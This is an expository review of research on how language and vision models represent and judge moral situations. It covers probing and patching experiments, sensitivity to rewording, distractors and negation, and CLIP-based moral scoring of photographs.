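*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out that if a model performs just as well without some information, it does not need that information for the task. A drop in performance, however, does not prove that the information was important, because removing it may also have removed something correlated with it. Unchanged performance can also mislead, since other parts of the model may compensate for what was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the loss.

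### One hundred dilemmas, told three ways

In the workshop paper *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz used these methods to study moral framing. They compared the pretrained (base) version of Google's Gemma-3-4B with the instruction-tuned version. The two have the same architecture and initial training, so any difference between them should come from the later training.

The texts describe 100 dilemmas, half from the manga *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version, each 400 to 900 characters long. The researchers trained probes to tell sympathetic from condemning versions and tested them only on dilemmas left out of training. They also measured how much higher the Yes-minus-No gap was for the sympathetic version than for the condemning one.

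| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" | 0.04 logits | 12.18 logits |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |

The average shift of 12.18 logits multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by almost 200,000. A few dilemmas with very large shifts raise this average, but even the median shift of 6.83 multiplies the odds by about 900. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model reads out the framing, not whether the model represents the framing.

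However, the versions differ in more than tone. In one dilemma, the sympathetic text praises Hodor, a servant who gives his life to hold a door shut while a girl escapes. The condemning text blames the family that used him, because he could not understand what they were asking. A question about whether "these actions" were justified would concern Hodor's actions in the first version and the family's in the second. People would probably change their answers too, so part of the shift may be a sensible response to different facts.

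Familiarity with the stories also contributes to the shift. In 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, replacing the names with labels such as "Civilian R" or "Homeland H" reduced the average shift from 8.96 to 6.19. In ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, the shift was still 10.78, so differences in these features alone do not explain it.

Writing style helped the probes. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier project that tested Gemma 3 4B on 40 of these dilemmas, reports a peak accuracy of 80% after controlling for style.

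In 17 dilemmas, the sympathetic version made the tuned model less likely to answer "Yes". In 15 of these, the narrator was a wrongdoer, such as an executioner or a war criminal. A sympathetic narrator therefore did not make the model more lenient when the narrator described an atrocity.

### The angle between framing and judgement

The researchers also compared two directions. The framing direction f is the average hidden state for sympathetic versions minus the average for condemning ones. The judgement direction j is the output layer's vector for "Yes" minus its vector for "No". The cosine between f and j measures how directly a change in framing would push the model towards "Yes".

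In the pretrained model, the cosine between f and j never exceeded 0.05 (an angle of about 87 degrees). In the tuned model, it reached 0.31 (about 72 degrees) at layer 25 of 34. Moving a hidden state 10 units along f therefore moves it at most 0.5 units along j in the pretrained model, compared with 3.1 units at layer 25 of the tuned model.

Two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The pretrained value is therefore close to noise, and the tuned value is well above it. The paper's headline figure, that the tuned model's cosine at layer 25 is 8.4 times the pretrained one, is less informative because its denominator is close to zero.

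The angle at layer 25 does not prove whether the model uses the framing. Later layers can still turn the framing into a judgement if the angle is a right angle, and a smaller angle does not guarantee that the framing affects the judgement. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into narrower features and ablated them. The features closest to the probe's direction were not the ones that most affected the model's answers.

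### Interventions on the tuned model

Konrad and colleagues therefore patched the final token's hidden state at layer 20 of the tuned model, using the 83 dilemmas in which the two versions' scores differed by at least 2 logits. Copying the state from the condemning to the sympathetic version recovered 0.89 of the score difference, and copying it the other way recovered 0.52. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn. Its average score was about −12 for condemning texts, −8 for abstract ones and 0 for sympathetic ones.

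Requiring a difference of at least 4 logits left 65 dilemmas and lowered the two figures to 0.79 and 0.23. The second figure is clearly sensitive to the choice of dilemmas. The patches also carried over everything else that differed between the texts, and the paper reports no control with an unrelated text.

The ablations are more convincing because they have random controls. Each layer of the model has eight attention heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel. Konrad and colleagues picked the ten heads that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" for sympathetic versions, and replaced each head's output with its average. The shift fell by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers changed the shift by only 0.23 on average.

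In another test, they removed the four directions that captured most of the variation in the differences between sympathetic and condemning versions. At layer 20 this reduced the shift by 76%, compared with at most 23% for any of 20 random sets of four directions. They seem to have chosen both the heads and the directions using the same dilemmas they tested them on, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger.

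In *Shingeki no Features*, steering along a single direction, the average framing direction, recovered less than 5% of the difference in judgement. So the tuned model does use information that distinguishes the versions, but in a more complicated way than the angle between two lines suggests.

### Did the pretrained model answer the question?

The claim about the pretrained model is much less well supported. A pretrained model continues text, and a question about a story does not have to be followed by "Yes" or "No". If the model gives both words low scores that hardly depend on the story, the gap between the scores will barely change with the framing or anything else in the story.

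The confidence interval suggests that something like this happened. Its width implies that the shift had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 logits across dilemmas, compared with about 14 in the tuned model. Such a small spread would also make patching useless, since hardly any dilemma would reach the required difference of 2 logits. The paper reports no patching of the pretrained model, so its statement that framing has "no causal effect" in that model rests on the lack of a shift and the near-right angle.

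Konrad and colleagues also checked other pairs of words. In the tuned model, the framing direction had an average peak cosine of 0.16 with nine evaluative pairs, such as "good" and "bad", and 0.04 with five neutral pairs, such as "cat" and "dog". In the pretrained model, the averages were 0.04 and 0.03. The lack of alignment is therefore not specific to "Yes" and "No". Even in the tuned model, "justified" and "unjustified" reached only 0.07, not much more than the 0.05 for "north" and "south". These cosines again measure angles between directions and don't test how the model answers.

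The nine other instruction-tuned models tested, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, all shifted towards "Yes" for sympathetic versions, by 3.6 to 17.8 logits. This is good evidence that tuned models respond to such texts, but it does not confirm the pretrained result, which comes from one model.

According to the paper's appendix, one way of loading Gemma 3 silently gives it a random output layer, which makes the cosines indistinguishable from noise. The researchers say they used a loader that avoids this. Since the pretrained cosines are close to noise, it would still be worth checking that the copy they used predicts ordinary text normally.

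*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) partly supports the conclusion with a different kind of answer. It examines the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect more intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Models rated how intentional such side effects were on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the difference between the ratings for harmful and beneficial effects, which was 3.15 for people.

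| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, after patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The last column shows the result of replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the pretrained model, using the best layer for each model. The study had no control that used other activations, and a patch that made the model give every scenario the same rating would also produce a difference of zero. Still, fine-tuning increased the difference in all three matched pairs of models. The pretrained differences for Llama and Gemma are small, but larger than random variation between the 283 runs would explain.

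Other work finds that pretrained models can use moral information. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that the directions through which moral content affects answers can be found in base models, and that fine-tuning changes them.

Konrad and colleagues' explanation is plausible, since *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that Pythia models encode whether a subject is singular or plural before their output layer expresses it. But Konrad and colleagues' experiment shows only that, with this prompt, framing did not change the pretrained Gemma's preference between "Yes" and "No". A better test would first show the model several answered examples and check that it says "Yes" to rescues and "No" to massacres. If it passed and framing still had no effect, there would be good reason to say that the model does not use the information.

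### Rules and consequences

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) varied the question instead of the story. Some questions named a rule, as in "Given the social rule that…, is this action acceptable?" Others asked the model to consider "the outcomes and effects on those involved". For each type of question, half of the actions were acceptable and half were not, which gave four groups of equal size. In one example, a man hugs a friend who is having a panic attack. In another, an accountant steals from his company.

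This balance makes it possible to separate the kind of question from the verdict. Shi trained one probe for each on the hidden states of instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the first probe's direction correlated at 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores along the second probe's direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the kind of question. The other models gave similar results. These results show that a single scale from strict to lenient cannot account for both distinctions, though the balanced training data also encouraged the two scores to be unrelated.

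Steering Qwen along the first direction raised its preference for "acceptable" on rule questions by 2.0 logits for acceptable actions and 2.9 for unacceptable ones. Steering the opposite way on consequence questions lowered it by 0.6 and 1.4 logits, respectively. With weaker steering, the average change, up or down, was 1.7 logits, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions. Two random directions are too few to tell how unusual the larger effect is.

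For rule questions about acceptable actions, the paper also reports a change of +2.0 in one table and −1.1 in another, apparently for the same model, layer and strength. It doesn't explain the contradiction. The direction clearly affects answers, but it is uncertain which way it shifts them.

Ablating the two directions had almost no selective effect. Shi suggests that the model stores the same information in several places. Shi claims only that the directions are sufficient to change answers, not that they are necessary. The model may also make little use of them unless a researcher adds a large vector.

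Shi is equally cautious about wording. The probe for the kind of question was 100% accurate on test questions built from the same templates as the training questions. It was right on only 19 of 32 newly written questions (59%), which is compatible with guessing, while a simple keyword detector was right 75% of the time. The probe's accuracy also fell to 52% on a set of questions in which both kinds began with nearly the same words. When the question mentioned neither rules nor consequences, the direction did not predict which kind of reasoning the model would use.

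Shi therefore describes the result as sensitivity to "moral reasoning style", not as evidence that the model reasons from rules or consequences. Even that description may claim too much, since the keyword detector scored better. The probes for five ethical frameworks in Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan's *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also depended partly on surface features of the question templates.

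### An audit of Llama 3.1 8B

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, June 2026, revised October 2026) recorded which neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts, but did not intervene on the neurons. The interpretability tool Transluce supplied an automatically written description of each neuron, and the researchers counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained words such as "fairness" or "harm".

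Around 5% of the listed neurons counted as ethical under this rule, whatever the type of prompt, but their rank varied more. The first ethical neuron typically came third in the list for 31 versions of the trolley problem, and ninth for other dilemmas and policy questions. In a prompt that asked the model to rank the five moral foundations, it came 78th, even though the prompt was full of moral vocabulary.

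Some trolley versions changed how the trolley could be diverted, for example with a laser sensor or a bribe, while others changed who was on the tracks, such as children or convicted criminals. Changing the mechanism rearranged the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing the people did. Dasdan and colleagues propose that a prompt's vocabulary selects a group of features, such as those for railways or medicine, and that the model then produces its answer within that frame. They acknowledge that the neurons may simply respond to words in the prompt, or that knowledge of railways and medicine may be a proper part of judging such cases.

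The ranking depends heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. It was among the ten most active neurons in every version of the trolley problem. If that neuron is not counted as ethical, the first ethical neuron typically ranks sixth or seventh instead of third. The scores also combine activity from reading the prompt with activity from writing the answer, so a neuron may have responded to moral words in the model's answer.

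The audit did not measure causal contribution. The researchers call for patching or ablation with the verdict as the outcome, repeated answers to each prompt, non-moral prompts for comparison, and paraphrases that keep the morally relevant facts the same. The neuron for ethical dilemmas would be an obvious place to start. If replacing its activity with its average value changed Llama's verdicts more than doing the same to equally active neurons, that would be evidence that the model uses it.

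## Testing for reliance on wording and irrelevant detail

Researchers can also edit the description, rather than intervene on the model, and check whether the moral score changes when it should. The table shows four kinds of edit to "A farmer shoots a stranger aiming at his child".

| Edit | Example | What a good score does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the meaning but few words | "aiming" becomes "waving" | Changes about as much as people's ratings | The score depends mostly on the unchanged words |
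| Change the words but keep the meaning | "child" becomes "kid" | Stays the same | The score depends on vocabulary or style |
| Add an irrelevant detail | "on a cloudy Tuesday" | Stays the same | The score depends on the mood, topic or length of the text |
| Negate | "does not shoot" | Changes as people's ratings do | The score depends on the topic of shooting |

Negation should not simply reverse the sign of the score, because people condemn murder but don't praise everyone who hasn't committed it. Researchers also need to combine the tests, because a score that never changed would pass the ones that use paraphrases and irrelevant details.

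### Thirty scenarios with small edits

In the rewording test mentioned earlier, Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from Dillion and colleagues and wrote a second version of each, with similar words but a different meaning. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur each rated both sets ten times. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

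Changing one letter, so that somebody cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him rather than to "shame" him, raises people's average rating from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating rises only from −3.90 to −3.82, so it still rates the shave as extremely wrong. In another pair, somebody closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour or an elderly mosquito can get in. People's rating is −2.36 for the neighbour and 1.22 for the mosquito, while the model's ratings are −3.47 and −3.28.

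Other pairs show the same problem, though the model responded partly to the change from cats to rats:

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Takes a shortcut → runs in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
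| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

All four models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original scenarios and much less on the reworded ones:

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
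| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |

A program that ignored every edit and repeated people's ratings of the original scenarios would reach a correlation of 0.54 on the reworded ones (last row). The two GPT models did no better than this baseline, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better. Fine-tuning on millions of human answers gave Centaur no advantage over the Llama model it was built from.

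### Absurd edits, few scenarios and older models

Some of the edits are absurd, such as a man blocking his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens" and somebody offering to help a neighbour "paint his dog". A model might reasonably treat such a sentence as a typing error, although the instructions told both people and models that strange behaviours were not errors. Many of the other edits describe ordinary events, such as running in a marathon to win. Removing six of the oddest pairs barely alters the average change, which is then 2.11 points for people and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini.

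The sample has only 30 scenarios, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's 0.53 runs from about 0.21 to 0.75.

The reworded scenarios are harder to rank, but this explains little of the drop in GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people's ratings from 0.99 to 0.53. The original scenarios are clearly good or clearly bad, while most of the reworded ones lie near the middle of the scale. The standard deviation of people's average ratings falls from 2.9 to 1.3. If GPT-4o-mini's errors had stayed the same size, this narrower range would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.95.

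A stronger objection is that all four models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a repetition with 2026 models, which may well handle "shave" and "shame" correctly. But newer models do not necessarily resemble people more. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which assistant training made models worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation. Agreement on average ratings can also hide other differences. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models broadly matched people's moral ratings of whistleblowers but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers.

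### Answers and vectors

The experiment by Schröder and colleagues measured only answers, and a model's hidden states may distinguish "shave" from "shame" even if its rating does not. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) found such a gap using pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. When Llama 3 and Mistral models processed both sentences together, a probe on their hidden states scored 0.90 at telling whether the meanings matched, while the models' own answers scored 0.61. Classifiers that used a separate embedding of each sentence did worse than the probe, even with 49,000 training pairs.

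Most moral scores use separate embeddings, which are strongly affected by shared words. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one sentence raised the similarity to 0.98. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a similarly worded sentence that had a different meaning. Shared words caused errors at every depth of the models, and training the models to produce better embeddings reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

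A fitted direction can still separate such vectors. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven embedding models on positive and negative sentences, mostly from film reviews. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a linear probe identified the sentiment with 91.3% accuracy on one of the two datasets. Yet the average cosine similarity was only 0.029 higher for two sentences with the same sentiment than for two with opposite sentiments. The direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounts for 4.3% of the variance in this model's embeddings, so the cosine similarity depends mostly on other differences between sentences. Tests that use edited pairs should therefore compare the fitted moral scores of the two versions, not measure the distance between their vectors.

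### Paraphrases and trivial details

General tests of embeddings show some dependence on wording. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase standard test texts, and embedding models scored lower on the paraphrased versions of most of the datasets.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest such test for moral verdicts. It tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Retelling the conflict from a different point of view, without the forum's typical language, changed 24.3%.

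Models sometimes change their verdict even when the text stays the same, so these figures need a baseline for random variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked about each original post three times and concluded that the effect of small edits is largely noise. The share of posts whose three verdicts were not all the same ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3.

That comparison is too lenient. Suppose a model departs from its usual verdict 4% of the time. Three verdicts will not all agree in 1 − 0.96³ − 0.04³ = 11.5% of cases, but one new verdict will differ from the majority in only about 4%. Since the 7.5% comes from single new verdicts, the right noise floor is well below the published one, and trivial edits probably have a small effect.

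The figure for retelling may be too high, because the researchers also adapted the question to each way of telling the story. Even on unedited posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts. The hidden state at the end of a prompt also depends on the question, so researchers should keep the question's wording fixed when comparing two versions of a situation.

### Emotional distractions

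Irrelevant text can have larger effects if it is emotional. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The texts describe experiences such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

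In one experiment, each story came before a dilemma from MoralChoice, with the word "Later" between them. In 687 clear-cut dilemmas, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Unpleasant stories lowered this probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in any model, so most of Llama's drop, about 20 points, must have come from adding any story, even a neutral one.

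Emotional tone mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. On 500 situations from the Commonsense Norm Bank, unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no story and 53 compared with neutral stories. On longer posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the stories also shifted verdicts, but not in a consistent direction. The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the three small open models.

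Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and increased the effect in Gemma and Llama. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped Qwen3-4B either. In one case, its reasoning suggested that trouble with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. The model seems to have predicted what someone in that mood would do instead of working out what they should do.

Shaw and colleagues did not test how the same stories affect people. They cite experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. If the aim is to match human judgements, the change in a model's ratings should therefore be compared with the change in people's ratings, which may not be zero.

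### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Most vignettes contain little except the morally relevant facts, which makes the task easier than judging a real situation. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked six models and a group of laypeople to list the morally relevant features of a situation and weigh them. Other people then compared pairs of answers. On 12 published vignettes, every model did at least as well as the laypeople.

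The researchers then prepared 12 new vignettes with less moral language and more irrelevant detail. In one, a man has to decide whether to grant his dying grandmother's request to end her life support. The text also mentions her blue hair, the white walls and the cold weather. On these vignettes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as laypeople, and so did professional philosophers.

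The differences are modest, although the paper calls this a "striking reversal". Claude did worst, with a log-odds of −0.35 against laypeople, which corresponds to judges preferring its answer in 1 / (1 + e^0.35) = 41% of comparisons. The laypeople also had an advantage, since the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each vignette.

The irrelevant details may not be the cause, because the new vignettes were also worded differently and could not have appeared in the models' training data. Giving each model the same vignette with and without the details would show whether the details are the cause.

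### Negation

Negation caused errors in the older embeddings described earlier, and newer generative models still have trouble with it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. A model that agrees with "He should rob the store" 40% of the time should agree with "He should not rob the store" about 60% of the time. The eight US commercial models agreed with the first statement 40% of the time but with the second only 2% of the time.

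Over all 14 dilemmas, these models were more consistent, agreeing with 25% of the "should" statements and 66% of the "should not" statements. Four small open models agreed with 24% and 23%, respectively. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act, so by their measure the small models endorsed the act 77% of the time when the statement was negated. A simpler explanation is that the small models disagree with most statements, regardless of content. Human coders checked a sample of answers from all the models and found that 38% of the supposed endorsements were not real.

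Negation can also be tested in the hidden states. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used a probe that needs no human labels. They added "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, and trained the probe to give the two copies probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one safe and one harmful. If S and H are the probe's outputs for the safe and harmful statements, the contradiction index is:

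CI = S_yes × H_yes + S_no × H_no

If the probe gives the safe statement 0.85 with "Yes" and 0.15 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.88 with "Yes" and 0.12 with "No", the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77. Both statements score higher with "Yes", although they contradict each other. If the scores for "Yes" and "No" are instead 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.14 and 0.86 for the harmful one, the index is 0.20.

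A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting its opposite:

PC = ± ½ [(S_yes − H_no)² + (S_no − H_yes)²]

The sign is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. Values near 0 are best, but a useless probe that always outputs 0.5 also scores 0. That probe's contradiction index would be 0.5, so researchers have to use the two measures together, along with the probe's accuracy.

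As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt", which would turn "Theft is not acceptable" into "Theft is ttt acceptable". If the probe reacted only to the presence of an extra word, the replacement would make no difference. In models with at least two billion parameters, it changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32. The index differed by only 0.07 between the negated pairs and a set that also included rephrased pairs. This is good evidence that the hidden states of these models reflect the meaning of "not".

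The information is easier to read at some layers than at others. Across the two main datasets, the probe reached 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in the larger models and at only 1.6% in the smaller ones. Most of the statements were claims about social groups, so the method still needs to be tested on descriptions of what somebody did or did not do. For encoders that handle negation poorly, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) proposes contrastive fine-tuning on examples generated by a language model.

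### A test for embeddings

A researcher can test any moral score read from an embedding with edited pairs:

1. Write about 100 pairs of situations in which changing a few words changes the meaning. Include some negations.
2. Write control pairs that keep the meaning, using paraphrases and irrelevant details.
3. Have people rate every situation, with each person seeing only one version. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 raters per version give the change in the average a standard error of 0.4 points.
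4. Fit the probe or direction on other situations, convert its scores to the human scale, and then leave it unchanged.
5. For each pair, subtract the original's rating from the edited version's to get the human change Δh, and do the same with the vector scores to get Δs.
6. Calculate the correlation between Δh and Δs, the share of pairs in which they have the same sign, and the slope b = Σ(Δh × Δs) / ΣΔh².

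A slope of 1 means the score changes as much as people's ratings do, on average. The ratings that Schröder and colleagues published show why all three figures are useful. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 pairs, and the two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.48. But the slope was only 0.12, so the model's rating typically changed about an eighth as much as people's did.

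The edits should move ratings in different directions. In all 30 of those pairs, the edit moved people's average rating away from the end of the scale where it started. A score that became more neutral whenever a sentence was odd would have moved in the right direction every time, regardless of what the edit had changed. Some pairs should therefore turn a neutral act into a good or bad one.

The control pairs also need about the same word overlap as the pairs that change the meaning. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. It is 7/9, or 0.78, for the "aiming" and "waving" sentences. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found an average overlap of about 0.72 between a text and a minimal edit that reversed its meaning, but only 0.06 between a text and a complete restatement. The reversal seemed to move the embedding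 less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons when overlap was not matched, but it moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons when overlap was held constant.

The average size of Δs in the control pairs shows how much wording alone changes the score. If the average is not clearly larger in the pairs that change the meaning, the score depends mainly on wording, even if it correlates at 0.95 with people's ratings of the unedited situations.

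## Encoding images of moral situations

People judge many situations from what they see. To give a photograph a moral score, a researcher can embed a caption written by a program, embed the photograph itself, or combine the two vectors. Most of this work uses CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP puts pictures and text in one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. In the versions that studies of moral judgement use, the image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Each encoder ends with a matrix of learned weights, which gives the image and text vectors the same number of entries, 512 in a common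 version.

Training is contrastive, as with the tweets described earlier, but each pair is a picture and its text. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible pairings, of which only N are correct. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, each with about a billion wrong pairings. For each picture, the same loss formula as before converts its cosine similarities to the texts in the batch into probabilities, and the loss is lower when the correct text has a higher probability. A second loss does the same for matching each text to its picture, and training minimises the average of the two.

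Suppose a batch has two photographs, and one of them has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other caption. With the temperature τ at its starting value of 0.07, the correct caption gets a probability of 81%. Training also adjusts τ and can lower it to 0.01, where the same cosines give the correct caption more than 99.99%. A picture and its caption can therefore be matched with near certainty while they are about 73 degrees apart in the shared space.

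CLIP learns moral information only as far as it helps to match pictures with texts, because nothing in its training concerns morality. Its text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens, which is enough for a caption but not for a typical forum post.

### Photographs with moral ratings

The main set of rated photographs is the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), for which Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) asked 476 online workers to find pictures that represented concepts such as theft, generosity or "people behaving immorally". The researchers removed pictures with restrictive licences, famous people, prominent text or logos, which left 2,941. Then 2,716 people in the United States and Australia rated the photographs from 1 to 5 on eight scales, so each photograph got about 35 ratings per scale.

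The morality scale runs from "immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy". The scales for the five moral foundations measure only how much a picture makes people think of a concept, so pictures of a rescue and a beating can both score 5 on the "care/harm" scale.

Individual raters often disagreed, but the averages had a reliability of at least 0.75 on every scale. A perfect predictor could therefore reach an R squared of at least about 0.75. People also rated how pleasant each picture in SMID was, so the partial correlation described earlier can show whether a moral score mainly measures pleasantness.

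### Captions, pictures or both

In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) compared the three methods on all 2,941 photographs in SMID. The dataset has no captions, so they generated them with Microsoft's Azure AI. They also tried Google's Vertex AI, but it would not caption some of the sensitive images.

They embedded the captions with CLIP and with six Sentence-BERT models, and the photographs with CLIP, once in colour and once in greyscale. For the joint vector, they added the CLIP vectors of a photograph and its caption. They then fitted a ridge regression for each scale on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the other 20%, or about 588. Ridge regression finds the weights w that minimise:

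‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

Here y contains the human ratings and each row of X is the vector for one photograph. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, which is 1 for a photograph rated 2 points above average and −1 for one rated 2 points below. Without the penalty, the best weight is 2, which fits both ratings exactly. With α = 2, the best weight is 4 / (2 + 2) = 1, so the predictions are only 1 point above and 1 point below average. Zhu and colleagues chose α by cross-validation on the training photographs.

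The table gives R squared on the test photographs, with the average taken over morality and the five foundations:

| Representation | Morality | Care | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts of the caption | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Caption, best Sentence-BERT model | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Caption, CLIP | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Greyscale photograph, CLIP | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
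| Colour photograph, CLIP | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Colour photograph and caption, CLIP | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The photographs did much better than the captions on every scale. For morality, the results correspond to correlations of roughly 0.82 for the colour photographs and 0.67 for the best captions.

Adding the caption to the photograph raised the average by only 0.005 and lowered the result for fairness. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that text can strengthen judgements from images, but a gain this small on one set of 588 photographs could easily be chance. The captioning program had seen only the photograph and could not add any facts about the scene, so a large gain would have been surprising. Adding the vectors also limits the regression in the same way as the additive scores described earlier, because the picture cannot reverse the meaning of the caption,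 apart from the effect of rescaling to length 1.

Removing the colour lowered the average by 0.04. Zhu and colleagues suggest that colour carries moral meaning for CLIP, as it does for people. But the average could also have dropped because colour helps to identify blood, fire and uniforms, or because CLIP tends to associate greyscale pictures with historical scenes.

The team also applied the joint model to New York Times photographs from 2010 to 2018. Photographs in health articles had the highest average predicted morality, 3.28 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.09 to 3.12 for sports, business, science and technology. Photographs from Africa and the Middle East, many of which showed war, scored lower than those from the United States. These differences may be real, but they need to be checked against human ratings, because nobody had rated the photographs and the model was trained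 on machine-generated captions but applied to the newspaper's own.

### Is text insufficient?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that text alone cannot capture people's fine-grained moral judgements of pictures, but their results show this only for short machine-made captions. The gap between 0.43 and 0.63 could come from facts the captioner left out, information the text encoder lost, or things that are hard to put into words. If a captioner describes a soldier hugging a frightened child as "a man holding a child", it leaves out that the man is a soldier and the child is frightened, though words could have expressed both.

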